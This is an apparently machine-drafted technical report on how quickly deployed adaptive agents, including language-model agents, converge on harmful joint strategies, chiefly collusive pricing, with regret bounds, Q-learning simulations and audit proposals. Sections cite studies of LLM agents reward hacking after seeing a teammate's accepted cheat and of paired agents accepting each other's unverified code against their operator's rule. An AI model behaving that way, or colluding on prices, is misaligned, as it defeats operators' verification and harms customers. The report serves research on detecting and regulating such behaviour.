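# How Quickly Deployed Adaptive Agents Could Converge on Harmful Joint Strategies

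## Joint strategies, rounds and the four ways agents adapt

An adaptive agent is a program that acts on its own and changes its behaviour based on the results. Suppose two online shops sell similar goods, and each has such an agent set its prices, with instructions only to earn as much as possible. The agents exchange no messages. How long will it take for both shops to charge too much, if they ever do?

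Economists call this outcome algorithmic collusion, and the best-known evidence for it comes from a simulation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pairs of simple learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other, and the programs consistently settled above the competitive level. This took hundreds of thousands of repetitions, and the economists left the time scale open. Firms have since begun giving this work to agents built on large language models, which can change their behaviour after reading a few lines of text. So the answer for the two shops depends on how their agents adapt and how much real time each repetition takes.

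### What makes a joint strategy harmful

A joint strategy is a pattern of behaviour that benefits each agent following it only if other agents follow it too, or benefits each agent more if they do. Driving on the left is one example. A high price in a market with two sellers is another, because a shop that charges a lot while its rival charges little loses most of its customers. Agents can follow a joint strategy without communicating, planning or intending to, and many joint strategies do good. A joint strategy becomes harmful when the agents gain at the expense of somebody outside the pattern.

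When agents coordinate on prices, the harm falls on the customer. It can also fall on a third party in the same market. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, model two traders with private information who would each earn an eighth more if both cut their orders by about a quarter, at the expense of the dealer who makes the market.

The loser can also be the operator, whoever runs the agents and relies on their work. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had two language-model agents check each other's code. Each agent was supposed to accept the other's work only after seeing a complete log, but the channel between them was too narrow to carry one, so they could follow the rule only by rejecting the work. A reward for correct verdicts gave them an incentive to accept. Many pairs came to accept each other's work despite the rule, and the operator lost the verification it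 had asked for. This is a borderline case under the definition, because each agent is rewarded for its own correct verdict whatever its partner does.

### Enforcement, copying and shared models

At least three processes can lead many agents to do the same thing, and they run at very different speeds. Matching behavior is therefore not enough to conclude that the agents have coordinated.

Enforcement is a response by rivals that makes it unprofitable to leave the joint strategy. One shop cuts its price, the other answers with cuts of its own, and the first shop ends up worse off than if it had stayed put. Agents that learn by trial and error can find this out only by living through it, which takes many rounds. (A round is one cycle in which each agent acts and sees the result; the pricing literature calls it a period.)

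Copying can spread a strategy among agents without any punishment. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave teams of agents programming problems with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Only 4% of agents cheated when their shared record held only honest work, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. One round of exposure was enough to cause this increase. This cheating is not a joint strategy, since the forbidden code passes the test whether or not a teammate also uses it, but a joint strategy can spread in the same way.

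Agents may also act alike because they are copies of one model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) separates this "monoculture", which comes from how the system was specified, from conformity, in which agents influence each other as they interact. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured monoculture by giving 16 language models and a group of people open-ended tasks, such as naming any city. When rewarded for matching, two independent copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people, even though the copies had no earlier rounds to learn from and no way to talk. When rewarded for differing, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people, so some of the similarity persists even when it costs the agents money.

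Agents also tend to make similar mistakes, especially when they run on the same model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that errors correlated at 0.68 between agents on the same model and at 0.40 between agents on different models. Ten copies forecasting together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Two shops that rent the same model could therefore post the same high price in the first round without any convergence. Renting from different vendors would weaken this effect but not remove it.

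### Four ways agents adapt

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, describe an agent in a market by its starting policy, which is its initial rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the procedure that updates this policy during play. Offline training produces the starting policy. In-context adaptation, memory and online fine-tuning can change it afterwards.

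Offline training is learning in simulation before release, where rounds run quickly and mistakes harm no one. In a language model, it changes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Calvano and colleagues used a simpler method, Q-learning, in which each program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from every price in every situation. After each round, the program corrects one entry, moving it part of the way towards the profit just earned plus the estimated value of what comes next. With 15 possible prices, and a situation defined by both firms' last prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The method is slow because each entry must be updated many times. The program takes the finished table into the market, but the table reflects how its training partner behaved, and a new partner may behave differently.

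In-context adaptation is a change in a language model's behaviour caused by what it reads during a task, while its weights stay fixed. In Tran and Yu's pricing runs, the model reads a description of the market, the last 30 rounds of prices with its own sales and profits, and a short note to itself, then sets a price. Very little data can cause such a change. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single accepted cheat in the record raised the share of cheats from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, though only from 17% to 58% for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The change is lost when the context is removed, unless something has saved a record of it.

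Agents can also adapt through memory, which consists of notes, logs or shared files that an agent writes and later reads back into its context. The weights stay fixed here too, and *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) classes both long-term memory and instructions as context. Memory differs from instructions in that the agent's file remains after the task ends. One saved line may be enough to change later behaviour, depending on its content. When Vaid passed only an agent's written notes to a fresh agent with a new problem, 39% cheated, compared with 32% without the bad example, which is little difference. Cahyono's agents, by contrast, kept a full record of their past episodes. After a notice that the reward had stopped, pairs on three different models still accepted each other's unverified work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes. Wiping both agents' memories ended this behaviour in every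 pair.

Online fine-tuning updates a released model's weights with data from its own use. A Q-learning program that keeps correcting its table while it trades does the same on a small scale. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) contrasts such agents with agents whose weights stay frozen and whose state sits in the "harness", the software around the model. Fine-tuning a language model generally takes far more data than changing its context. Figures from one system don't transfer to another, but as an indication of scale, Tran and Yu's reinforcement learning, which rewarded small models for profit in simulated markets, took about 100,000 rounds of play over at most a few hundred training steps.

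A change to the weights persists after the task ends and affects every copy that runs on the new weights. Such a change can begin as a stored note. *ENGRAM* (2026) describes a system that trains stored experience into the weights, then compares the updated model without its notes to the original model with them to decide whether to delete the record. An operator who trains a bad habit into the weights this way can no longer remove it by wiping the memory, the remedy that worked for Cahyono.

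### The two-firm pricing game

Much of the evidence on pricing agents comes from the game that Calvano and colleagues used and later studies took over. Two firms make similar products at a cost of 1 per unit. In every round they set their prices, p₁ and p₂, at the same moment, and each customer buys from one firm, from the other, or from neither. Firm 1's share of the customers is

q₁ = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂ + 1), where w₁ = exp((2 − p₁) / 0.25)

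and w₂ is the same expression with p₂. The 2 stands for the quality of the product and the 0.25 for how different the two products seem to customers; the lone 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. A firm's profit is its margin times its share, (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

Two prices serve as landmarks. At the competitive price, 1.473, no firm gains by changing its price alone; game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The monopoly price, 1.925, maximises the firms' total profit, and *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) treats it as the theoretical ceiling for judging collusion. The formula gives these profits:

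| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 1 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.473, firm 2 charges 1.925 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 0.17 |

Customers pay 31% more at the monopoly price than at the competitive price, and the share who buy anything falls from 94% to 73%.

The last row shows that a firm whose rival charges 1.925 earns more by undercutting. Its most profitable price is about 1.66, still above 1.473, which brings in 0.41, a gain of roughly 0.07 for one round. If both firms then spend a single round at the competitive price, the undercutter earns 0.11 less in that round than it would have at the high price, which outweighs its gain. So in this game even brief retaliation can keep prices high, provided the other firm does retaliate.

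The collusion index in the right-hand column puts any outcome on one scale:

collusion index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Profit here means the average per firm. If each firm earns 0.28, the index is (0.28 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or 0.5. Some studies also apply the formula to prices, which can give a different result. If two firms both charge 2.00, which is above the monopoly price, the price index is 1.17 but the profit index is just below 1.

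### Why a high index does not show enforcement

The index measures an outcome, so several things besides enforcement can raise it, some of them almost trivial. Q-learning programs begin by trying prices at random. Calvano and colleagues' pairs therefore had a fairly high index before they had learned anything, because the average available price was above the competitive one. Their list of 15 prices also lacked the exact competitive price, and rounding up to the next price on the list was enough to give an index of 0.12.

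Other causes are failures to learn. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak in which firms chose quantities. Programs with no memory of past actions, which cannot punish anyone, restricted output even more than programs with memory did. Language models can fail in another way. Tran and Yu found that pairs of Phi-4, an open model, averaged a price index of 0.85, close to the level of a full cartel. When they multiplied every amount of money in the game by ten, which leaves the economics unchanged, the index dropped to −0.09 because the model had been reacting to the size of the numbers.

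To find out whether agents are enforcing a high price, an experimenter has to force one agent to cut its price and watch how the other responds. Calvano and colleagues did this after their programs had settled. The rival cut its own price in reply, both prices climbed back over several rounds, and in more than 95% of cases the forced cut lost money. Tran and Yu refined the test for language models by cloning a running market and forcing a cut only in the clone, with the same random draws in both copies. Even a firm that cares only about the current round's profit lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit its rival cuts, so a reply has to be larger than that to count as enforcement.

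Their most telling result concerns two models, one trained against a scripted rival that copied its last price and the other against a scripted rival that kept undercutting it. Each model then played a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit, so an observer could not distinguish them by their prices or profits. When one model in each pair was forced to cut its price by 10%, the first model's copy did not respond and the cut was profitable, while the second model's copy matched the cut in full and the cut lost money. This enforcement appeared in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

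Customers lose the same amount whether or not anyone enforces the high price. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) treats anti-competitive pricing as the broad category, and collusion as the narrower case in which several firms' behaviour jointly sustains the high price. The difference affects how long the harm lasts, because one firm that tries a lower price and keeps the gain can bring down a high price that nobody enforces. It also affects timing, because the index may rise many rounds before any enforcement exists.

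### From rounds to calendar time

One relation connects all of this to the shops' question:

calendar time = rounds to coordination × round length

Rounds to coordination is the number of rounds before a stable joint strategy appears, and it can vary greatly with the measure a study uses. Calvano and colleagues counted a pair as settled once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds in a row, so no pair could settle in fewer than 100,000 rounds, although profits began to rise well before that. Cahyono counted collusion as formed at the second episode in which both agents accepted, which can happen within a handful of episodes. Theorists instead measure how quickly an agent's regret shrinks, where regret is how much more the agent would have earned by always taking the single action that turned out best.

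Round length is the real time one round takes, including the wait for its result. The full version of *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) estimates that 10,000 rounds take about three months when prices update every 15 minutes, as on Amazon. At one round per second, they take under three hours. If a shop can change its price every 15 minutes but gets its sales data only once a night, each round lasts a day and 10,000 rounds take 27 years.

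Rounds take almost no time in simulation. With mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs took 850,000 rounds on average to settle. Those rounds ran in a few seconds on a computer, but at 15 minutes each they would take about 24 years of trading.

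## What game theory proves about the speed of learning

Calvano and colleagues' figure of 850,000 rounds applies to one algorithm in one game. For another family of learning rules, theorists have proved how many rounds are enough for agents to reach a certain kind of equilibrium in any game with a finite list of actions. Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* that these rules drive superhuman poker programs and that researchers also use them to model bidders in advertising auctions. The theorems mostly do not establish whether the equilibrium harms anyone.

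### Regret and the Hedge rule

Suppose a shop picks one of K prices in each of T rounds. Let uₜ(p) be the profit that price p would have earned in round t, given what the rival charged, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shop's regret is the profit it missed by not sticking to the best single price:

regret = max over p of [u₁(p) + … + u_T(p)] − (the shop's own total profit)

If the shop earned 30 over 100 rounds and a constant price of 1.60 would have earned 36, its regret is 6, or 0.06 per round. If a shop picks prices at random, its own profit here means its expected profit.

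The regret calculation keeps the rival's prices as they were, although a real rival might have responded to a constant price of 1.60 by cutting its own.

The standard rule for keeping regret low is Hedge, also called multiplicative weights. It works as follows:

1. Give every price a weight of 1.
2. Pick a price at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, work out what every price would have earned, including those not picked.
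4. Multiply each price's weight by exp(η × its profit), then go back to step 2.

The learning rate is η. With η = 0.2, a price that would have earned 0.4 gains 8.3% in weight, and one that would have earned 0.2 gains 4.1%. One round makes little difference, but if the gap persists for 50 rounds, the better price becomes 7.4 times as likely as the other.

The proof that this works tracks the sum of all the weights, which starts at K. If the best price would have earned G* in total, its weight alone ends at exp(ηG*), so the sum ends at least that high. There is also a limit from above. In a round where the shop expects a profit of g, the sum grows by a factor of at most exp(ηg + η²/8). After T rounds it is therefore at most K × exp(ηG + Tη²/8), where G is the shop's own total. Taking logarithms of both limits gives

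regret = G* − G ≤ (ln K)/η + Tη/8

A small η makes the first term large because the shop is slow to move away from bad prices, and a large η makes the second term large because the shop overreacts to each round. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln K / T), where regret is at most √(T ln K / 2), or √(ln K / 2T) per round. The bound comes from a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, and *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it with the same constant.

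### From low regret to equilibrium

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution of joint play from which no agent gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. If every agent has low regret, their average joint play is close to such an equilibrium, almost by definition.

Imagine a referee who picks one of the past T rounds at random and has every agent repeat what it did in that round. This is what theorists call average play. Before the draw, one shop considers opting out and charging a fixed price p instead. Its expected profit from opting out is the average of uₜ(p) over the T rounds, and its expected profit from staying in is the average of what it actually earned. The difference is its regret against p, divided by T. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, writes the result as an exact equation:

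equilibrium error = (largest regret of any agent) / T

The agents' play can become correlated through their shared history, without a real referee or messages. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026) point out in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* that agents can randomise independently in every round and still produce correlated play on average. If both shops charge a high price in the first half of the rounds and a low price in the second half, their average play is perfectly correlated.

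### An example with 15 prices

If the shop can work out what every price would have earned, the Hedge bound on its error after T rounds is √(ln 15 / 2T), given 15 prices (the number on Calvano and colleagues' list) and profits between 0 and 1. Setting this bound equal to a target error of 0.05 gives T = 2.708 / 0.005, or 542 rounds.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) explains that a seller can estimate what it would have earned at another price if it sees its rival's price and knows how customers respond to the two prices. A seller that sees only its own sales learns about just the price it charged in each round, so it needs a different learning rule.

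The usual choice is Exp3, from *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002). Like Hedge, it keeps weights, but it also reserves a small share of its choices for prices chosen uniformly at random, so that it never stops trying any price. It also credits the chosen price with its profit divided by the probability of choosing it, and credits the other prices with nothing. For example, a price chosen with probability 0.1 that earns a profit of 0.3 receives a credit of 3. The credits are right on average, since 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, but they are very noisy, and the noise takes many rounds to average out.

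Auer and colleagues prove a regret of at most 2.63 × √(T K ln K). With 15 prices, this bound falls to 0.05 per round after about 112,000 rounds, 207 times as many as for Hedge. The number of prices accounts for a factor of 15, and the constants account for the remaining factor of about 14. A better proof in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) removes much of the second factor. It bounds the regret of a slightly simpler version of Exp3 by √(2T K ln K), which falls to 0.05 per round after 32,500 rounds.

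Both Exp3 figures assume that the payoffs in each round do not depend on what the shop did earlier. An adaptive rival violates this assumption. *Regret Analysis* gives a bound against such rivals for a modified rule, Exp3.P.

| What the shop sees | Rule | Bound on regret per round | Rounds to reach 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every price's profit | Hedge | √(ln K / 2T) | 542 |
| Only its own profit | Exp3, tighter constant | √(2K ln K / T) | 32,500 |
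| Only its own profit | Exp3, original constant | 2.63 × √(K ln K / T) | 112,000 |
| Only its own profit, from rivals that react | Exp3.P | (5.15 × √(K ln K) + √(K / ln K)) / √T | 495,000 |

If prices change every 15 minutes, 542 rounds take under six days and 112,000 take more than three years.

Each of these counts is an upper limit, a number of rounds that is certainly enough. A proof with a worse constant gives a larger count for the same rule. The Hedge proof in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), for instance, gives 2,167 rounds instead of 542. Lower limits also exist but are weak at this scale. *Regret Analysis* proves that no rule that uses only its own payoffs can guarantee a regret below √(TK)/20, which in the example excludes only runs of fewer than 15 rounds. Under this theory, agents could settle much sooner than the table suggests.

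### Faster rates when every agent makes predictions

Hedge's bound holds even if an adversary designs the payoffs to mislead it. But when the other players are also learners, their probabilities shift only slightly from round to round, so this round's payoffs are a good forecast of the next round's. Optimistic Hedge therefore counts the latest round's payoffs twice, the second time as a forecast, and removes that forecast once the actual payoffs are known. In step 4, it now multiplies each weight by exp(η × (2uₜ(p) − uₜ₋₁(p))).

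Syrgkanis, Agarwal, Luo and Schapire showed in 2015 that when every agent uses a rule of this kind, each agent's regret grows no faster than T^(1/4), compared with T^(1/2) for Hedge. In *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games*, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2021) lowered the bound to a power of ln T, so that the equilibrium error falls almost as fast as 1/T. This bound grows much more slowly with T, but it is not a better estimate of waiting time, because it contains (ln T)⁴, which stays above √T until T reaches about 200 billion.

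Better bounds soon followed. *Cautious Optimism* (2025) reduced the growth to ln T, using a learning rate that drops when an agent is doing much better than any fixed action. In 2026, *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* achieved the same growth with plain Optimistic Hedge. Several groups then removed T from the bound altogether, so an agent's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long play continues. Ha proved this for Optimistic Hedge, but the proof doesn't give the size of the limit. Two other teams gave formulas for the limit, one growing with the 3rd power of the number of agents and the other with the 21st.

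Soleymani and Piliouras have the most usable result. Their rule limits each agent's regret to 96 × √N × (2 + ln K), where N is the number of agents. With two shops and 15 prices, this limit is 639, so an error of 0.05 is guaranteed only after about 12,800 rounds, 24 times as many as under the old Hedge bound. The new bound becomes the tighter of the two only after about 300,000 rounds, when the error is down to 0.002. The logarithmic bound is even slower in this example, at nearly 11 million rounds with the explicit constants that Dagan and colleagues give for it. The theoretical advances since 2015 have therefore not shortened the guaranteed wait at the accuracy a market is likely to need. Agents using the newer rules may still settle faster in practice, since the large constants come from the proofs.

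Dagan and colleagues also found that a guarantee proved for two agents, such as two sellers in a market, can fail when a third joins. With two agents, a suitable learning rate keeps the regret of Optimistic Hedge below a constant multiple of K ln K forever. For three agents, they construct games in which some agent's regret reaches a level exponential in K and, for all but extremely small learning rates, keeps growing in proportion to T. In these games, two agents fall into a cycle of four rounds while a third observes them. The third agent's optimistic forecasts would help if play changed slowly, but they are always out of step with a cycle this fast, so the agent would do better with a fixed action. The games are artificial, and the rule of Soleymani and Piliouras avoids the problem.

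### Average play and actual play

Every rate so far describes average play, which can converge even if the agents never settle. Two shops could cycle between high and low prices forever while the average over all their rounds gets steadily closer to an equilibrium. Ordinary Hedge is known to behave this way in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and in some cases its round-by-round play moves ever further from equilibrium. Customers pay today's price, so a guarantee about the latest round, called last-iterate convergence, is more useful to them.

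Such guarantees exist mainly for zero-sum games. They can be strong when each agent sees the payoff of every action. *The Harder Path* (2026) cites a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor each round, although Dagan and colleagues caution that this kind of convergence is not necessarily fast. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general way to turn a rule whose average converges into one whose latest play converges. Progress is slow when agents see only their own payoffs. The first rate for ordinary two-player games, in 2023, was T^(−1/8). *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate* reaches T^(−1/5) for networks of zero-sum games, and *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (2026) reaches T^(−1/4) for a broad class of two-player ones.

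These exponents make an enormous difference to the number of rounds. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| What converges | What agents see | Error after T rounds | Extra rounds for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average play, any game (Hedge) | Every payoff | T^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| Average play, any game (Soleymani and Piliouras) | Every payoff | T^(−1) | 10 times |
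| Average play, any game (Exp3) | Own payoff | T^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| Latest play, zero-sum games | Every payoff | T^(−1) | 10 times |
| Latest play, zero-sum games | Own payoff | T^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |
| Latest play, networks of zero-sum games | Own payoff | T^(−1/5) | 100,000 times |

Pricing is not a zero-sum game, because both shops earn more when both charge more. So none of the last-iterate rates in the table apply to the shops, and theory gives no general limit on how long their actual prices can keep changing.

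### Why Nash equilibrium is harder to reach

A Nash equilibrium, such as the competitive price in the two-firm game, is a stricter condition than a coarse correlated equilibrium, because each agent must randomise independently. Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, asked how long agents take to reach a Nash equilibrium if each initially knows only its own payoffs. The agents can learn about each other only by watching what the others do, and each round of play reveals a limited number of bits, so the number of bits they must exchange sets a minimum number of rounds.

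For equilibria with randomised play, their argument uses a family of games in which every agent has two actions. The games differ only in agent 2's payoffs, but agent 1 has to randomise with a different probability in each one to be in equilibrium. With n agents the family has 2^(2^(n−2)) members, so agent 1 has to receive at least 2^(n−2) bits to identify the game. Together the agents reveal at most n bits per round. Ignoring constant factors, the number of rounds needed therefore grows at least as fast as 2^n / n, which is around 100 for 10 agents, 52,000 for 20 and 36 million for 30.

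Hart and Mansour showed that agents can reach a correlated equilibrium of the same kinds of games with communication that grows only polynomially with the number of agents, so the size of the payoff tables can't be the only reason that reaching a Nash equilibrium is slow. One reason they suggest for the gap is that a correlated equilibrium is a solution to a finite list of linear inequalities, whereas a Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of a nonlinear function. In their procedure, the agents all run the same calculation, and at each step each agent only has to announce its own expected payoff. Coarse correlated equilibria are easier still to reach, since every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one. The figure of 542 rounds in the pricing example is the same for 2 firms or 200, because Hedge's bound holds for each agent whatever the others do.

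Hart and Mansour's method could not handle approximate Nash equilibria, so it was still possible that agents could get close to an equilibrium quickly. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2016) showed that, for some fixed level of error, the number of rounds needed is still exponential in the number of agents, even if a small fraction of them may play any strategy. For two agents, the minimum number of rounds grows only as a small power of the number of actions, so it does not rule out fast convergence with 15 prices.

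The lower bounds offer only limited reassurance about large populations of agents. They describe the hardest games, and many real games are easy. They also assume that agents start without knowing each other's payoffs. Copies of one model with the same instructions can guess each other's payoffs from their own, so the bounds do not cover them.

### What the rates say about harm

A regret bound limits the time until average play is close to some coarse correlated equilibrium. Competitive pricing is one such equilibrium, but the bound does not determine whether the agents approach it or one that is worse for customers.

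The bound does seem to exclude a steady monopoly price. If both firms in the two-firm pricing game charge 1.925, each forgoes about 0.07 per round by not undercutting, so its average regret never falls below 0.07. But the 542-round figure allows an error of 0.05, which is compatible with near-monopoly profits in this game. If both firms charge 1.80 in every round, each earns 0.327, a collusion index of 0.9, and the best alternative price, about 1.61, would bring in only 0.037 more per round, which is within the allowed error. Tightening the target to 0.01 multiplies every Hedge and Exp3 count by 25, to about 13,500 and 2.8 million rounds with the original constants, and two firms that both charge 1.64 would still pass, with an index of 0.55.

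The theory does not cover enforcement. The classic result on enforcement is the folk theorem. As Arunachaleswaran and colleagues summarise it for pricing, any pair of prices that gives both sellers at least their competitive profit can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. The simplest way to sustain such prices is to threaten to charge the competitive price forever after any cut. A firm that undercuts 1.925 then earns 0.41 once and 0.223 in every later round, instead of 0.337 in every round. Keeping the price at 1.925 is the better choice if the firm values next round's profit at 39% or more of this round's, as it would with any realistic interest rate.

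The folk theorem shows that many harmful equilibria exist. It does not establish how long learners would take to reach one, or why they would settle on the monopoly price rather than the competitive price or one in between. Regret bounds do not establish the time either, because regret is calculated as if rivals would not have reacted to a different choice, whereas threats work only because rivals would react. An agent that stays in an enforced cartel therefore has high regret even though it is acting sensibly.

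Low regret alone does not ensure that agents are safe. Nadav and Piliouras showed in 2010 that markets in which the cheaper seller takes every customer have coarse correlated equilibria with prices above the competitive level. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that, in the same kind of market, average play converges to competitive prices if both sellers use "mean-based" rules such as Hedge, which almost never pick an action with a clearly worse record.

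*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* has a more worrying result in which only one seller has to be a learner. The first seller commits to any no-regret rule, and the second then chooses a pricing strategy to suit that rule. The second seller can even draw its prices from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the first seller does. If the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, both sellers end up with a constant fraction of the monopoly revenue.

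A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let prices run from 0 to 1, with customers always buying the cheaper product. The second seller randomises so that its price is at or above x with probability 0.37/x, for every x between 0.37 and 1. A first seller that charges just under x then wins with that probability, so it earns x × 0.37/x = 0.37 on average at any of these prices. A slight change to the distribution is therefore enough to make the highest price the most profitable. The first seller learns to charge nearly 1, and the second wins whenever its own price is lower, which also earns it 0.37 on average. Customers pay 0.74 on average, against a competitive price close to zero. This matches the level of 2/e for which Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give numerical evidence.

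Neither seller makes threats, and the learner performs well. The tilt works reliably only if it outweighs the learner's average regret, so in this case a learner whose average regret falls faster can be steered toward the harmful outcome sooner.

### Regret as a test for collusion

Regulators could use regret as evidence. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose auditing a seller's own data for calibrated regret, a stricter measure that other authors call swap regret. Ordinary regret compares what a seller earned over its whole history with what it would have earned at one fixed price. Calibrated regret makes a separate comparison for each price the seller used, for example by checking whether another price would have earned more in the rounds when it charged 1.80. If both sellers in a two-seller market have vanishing calibrated regret, prices converge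 to the competitive level.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) strengthens the case for this stricter standard. It shows that an opponent can manipulate algorithms with low ordinary regret into posting high prices, which a rule against ordinary regret would not catch. An auditor sees only what the seller earned at the prices it charged and has to infer what it would have earned at others, so the 2024 audit worked only for algorithms that gave every price some chance of being used. The 2025 audit drops this requirement. It computes the highest calibrated regret consistent with the data and fails the seller if that figure is too high.

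The audit has to cover every seller. In the example with the randomising rival, the learner could pass even the strict test, but the rival would fail because it could have earned far more by undercutting a price near 1. The tolerance also matters. For a seller that never changes its price, calibrated regret equals ordinary regret, so an audit that tolerates regret of 0.05 per round would clear both firms at 1.80. A stricter tolerance requires more data, and a seller that changes its price once a day generates only 365 rounds a year.

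### Assumptions that live markets break

The proofs assume that the game stays fixed, but in a market, demand shifts, costs change and competitors come and go. Theorists can handle some of these changes. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) studies games that move between known kinds of states, such as high and low stock, and still gets an error that falls like ln T / T. Unpredictable drift is harder to handle. *Regret Analysis* notes that regret can then lose its meaning, because the best fixed action may itself do badly. Even if a shop does as well as it would have with the best constant price, that may be a poor guide to where the market will settle.

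The fast rates also require each agent to observe the exact expected payoff of every action. Dagan and colleagues state that their agents observe these averages, not the results of individual draws. A shop, by contrast, observes only a handful of sales on a particular afternoon. Even if it knows its rival's price, it has to estimate how customers would have reacted to a price it did not charge.

The fast rates hold only if every agent runs the same rule, and Optimistic Hedge also requires every agent to use the same learning rate. For agents whose opponents don't meet these conditions, Soleymani and Piliouras provide a fallback that adds 21 × √(T(2 + ln K)) to their bound. In the 15-price example, this raises the guaranteed number of rounds from 12,800 to about 856,000. Competing firms have no reason to choose the same rule unless they rent it from the same vendor.

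Language-model agents depart from the theory in a more basic way. Hedge starts with every price equally likely and adjusts those probabilities in small steps, and the bounds measure how long it takes to learn from that starting point. A language model does neither, so it could learn more slowly than the upper bounds allow, or charge a high price in the first round despite the lower bounds.

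## Simulated agents trained together, then matched with strangers

Regret bounds don't determine which equilibrium the learners approach. Economists study this by letting simulated pricing programs play each other until they settle, then checking the prices. Most of this work uses Q-learning, the table-based method used by Calvano and colleagues. No theorem guarantees that two Q-learning programs will settle, and the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that the method is widespread in real pricing. The simulations are still useful because they show how long a pair takes to coordinate and how much of that coordination remains after a change of partner.

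### One round of Q-learning

In the two-firm pricing game, each of the 225 possible pairs of last-round prices has its own 15 entries in the program's table. A round goes like this:

1. The program looks up the 15 entries for the last pair of prices.
2. With probability ε it picks a price at random. Otherwise it picks the price with the highest entry.
3. It observes its profit and the rival's new price.
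4. It corrects the one entry it has just used:

new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × highest entry in the new situation)

In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment the learning rate is 0.15, and 0.95 is the value of next round's profit relative to this round's.

Suppose both firms charged about 1.85 last round, and the entry for answering with 1.66 is 6.00. The program charges 1.66 and earns 0.38, and the highest entry for the new pair of prices is 5.60. The term in brackets is 0.38 + 0.95 × 5.60 = 5.70, which lowers the entry from 6.00 to 5.955 and leaves the other 3,374 entries unchanged.

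The rival's reaction to the price cut affects this calculation only through the 5.60. If the rival tends to answer low prices with low prices, the entries for that situation gradually fall, and undercutting becomes less attractive to the program. Q-learning has no other way to learn that a price cut brings retaliation.

### Why Q-learning is slow

The programs' initial random experimentation fades slowly. In the main experiment, the probability of a random choice after t rounds is exp(−0.000004 × t). This is 67% after 100,000 rounds, 37% after 250,000, and 2% after about a million.

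Calvano and colleagues chose this slow schedule so that random choices alone would update each entry about 20 times. The arbitrary starting value makes up about half of an entry after four updates, but less than 4% after 20.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) gives 67,500 rounds as the time needed to visit each of 3,375 entries twenty times if both programs priced at random throughout, and explains why the real number is much higher. A rival that prices at random does not react to anything, so a price cut does not reduce later profits, and the best choice is whatever earns the most in the current round. A program can learn about retaliation only once its rival has mostly stopped experimenting. By then the program also rarely experiments, so it tries few price cuts from which it could learn.

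### Where the programs settled

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of 100 learning rates and 100 exploration schedules. Nearly all sessions settled, after about 400,000 rounds when the programs explored little and several million when they explored a lot. The average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across all settings, and 0.85 in the main experiment. By the demand formula, two firms with an index of 0.85 would both charge about 1.77, 20% above the competitive price.

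In 28% of the sessions, both firms ended up charging the same constant price, and in 37% they ended up charging different constant prices. In the rest, prices kept cycling, usually between two levels.

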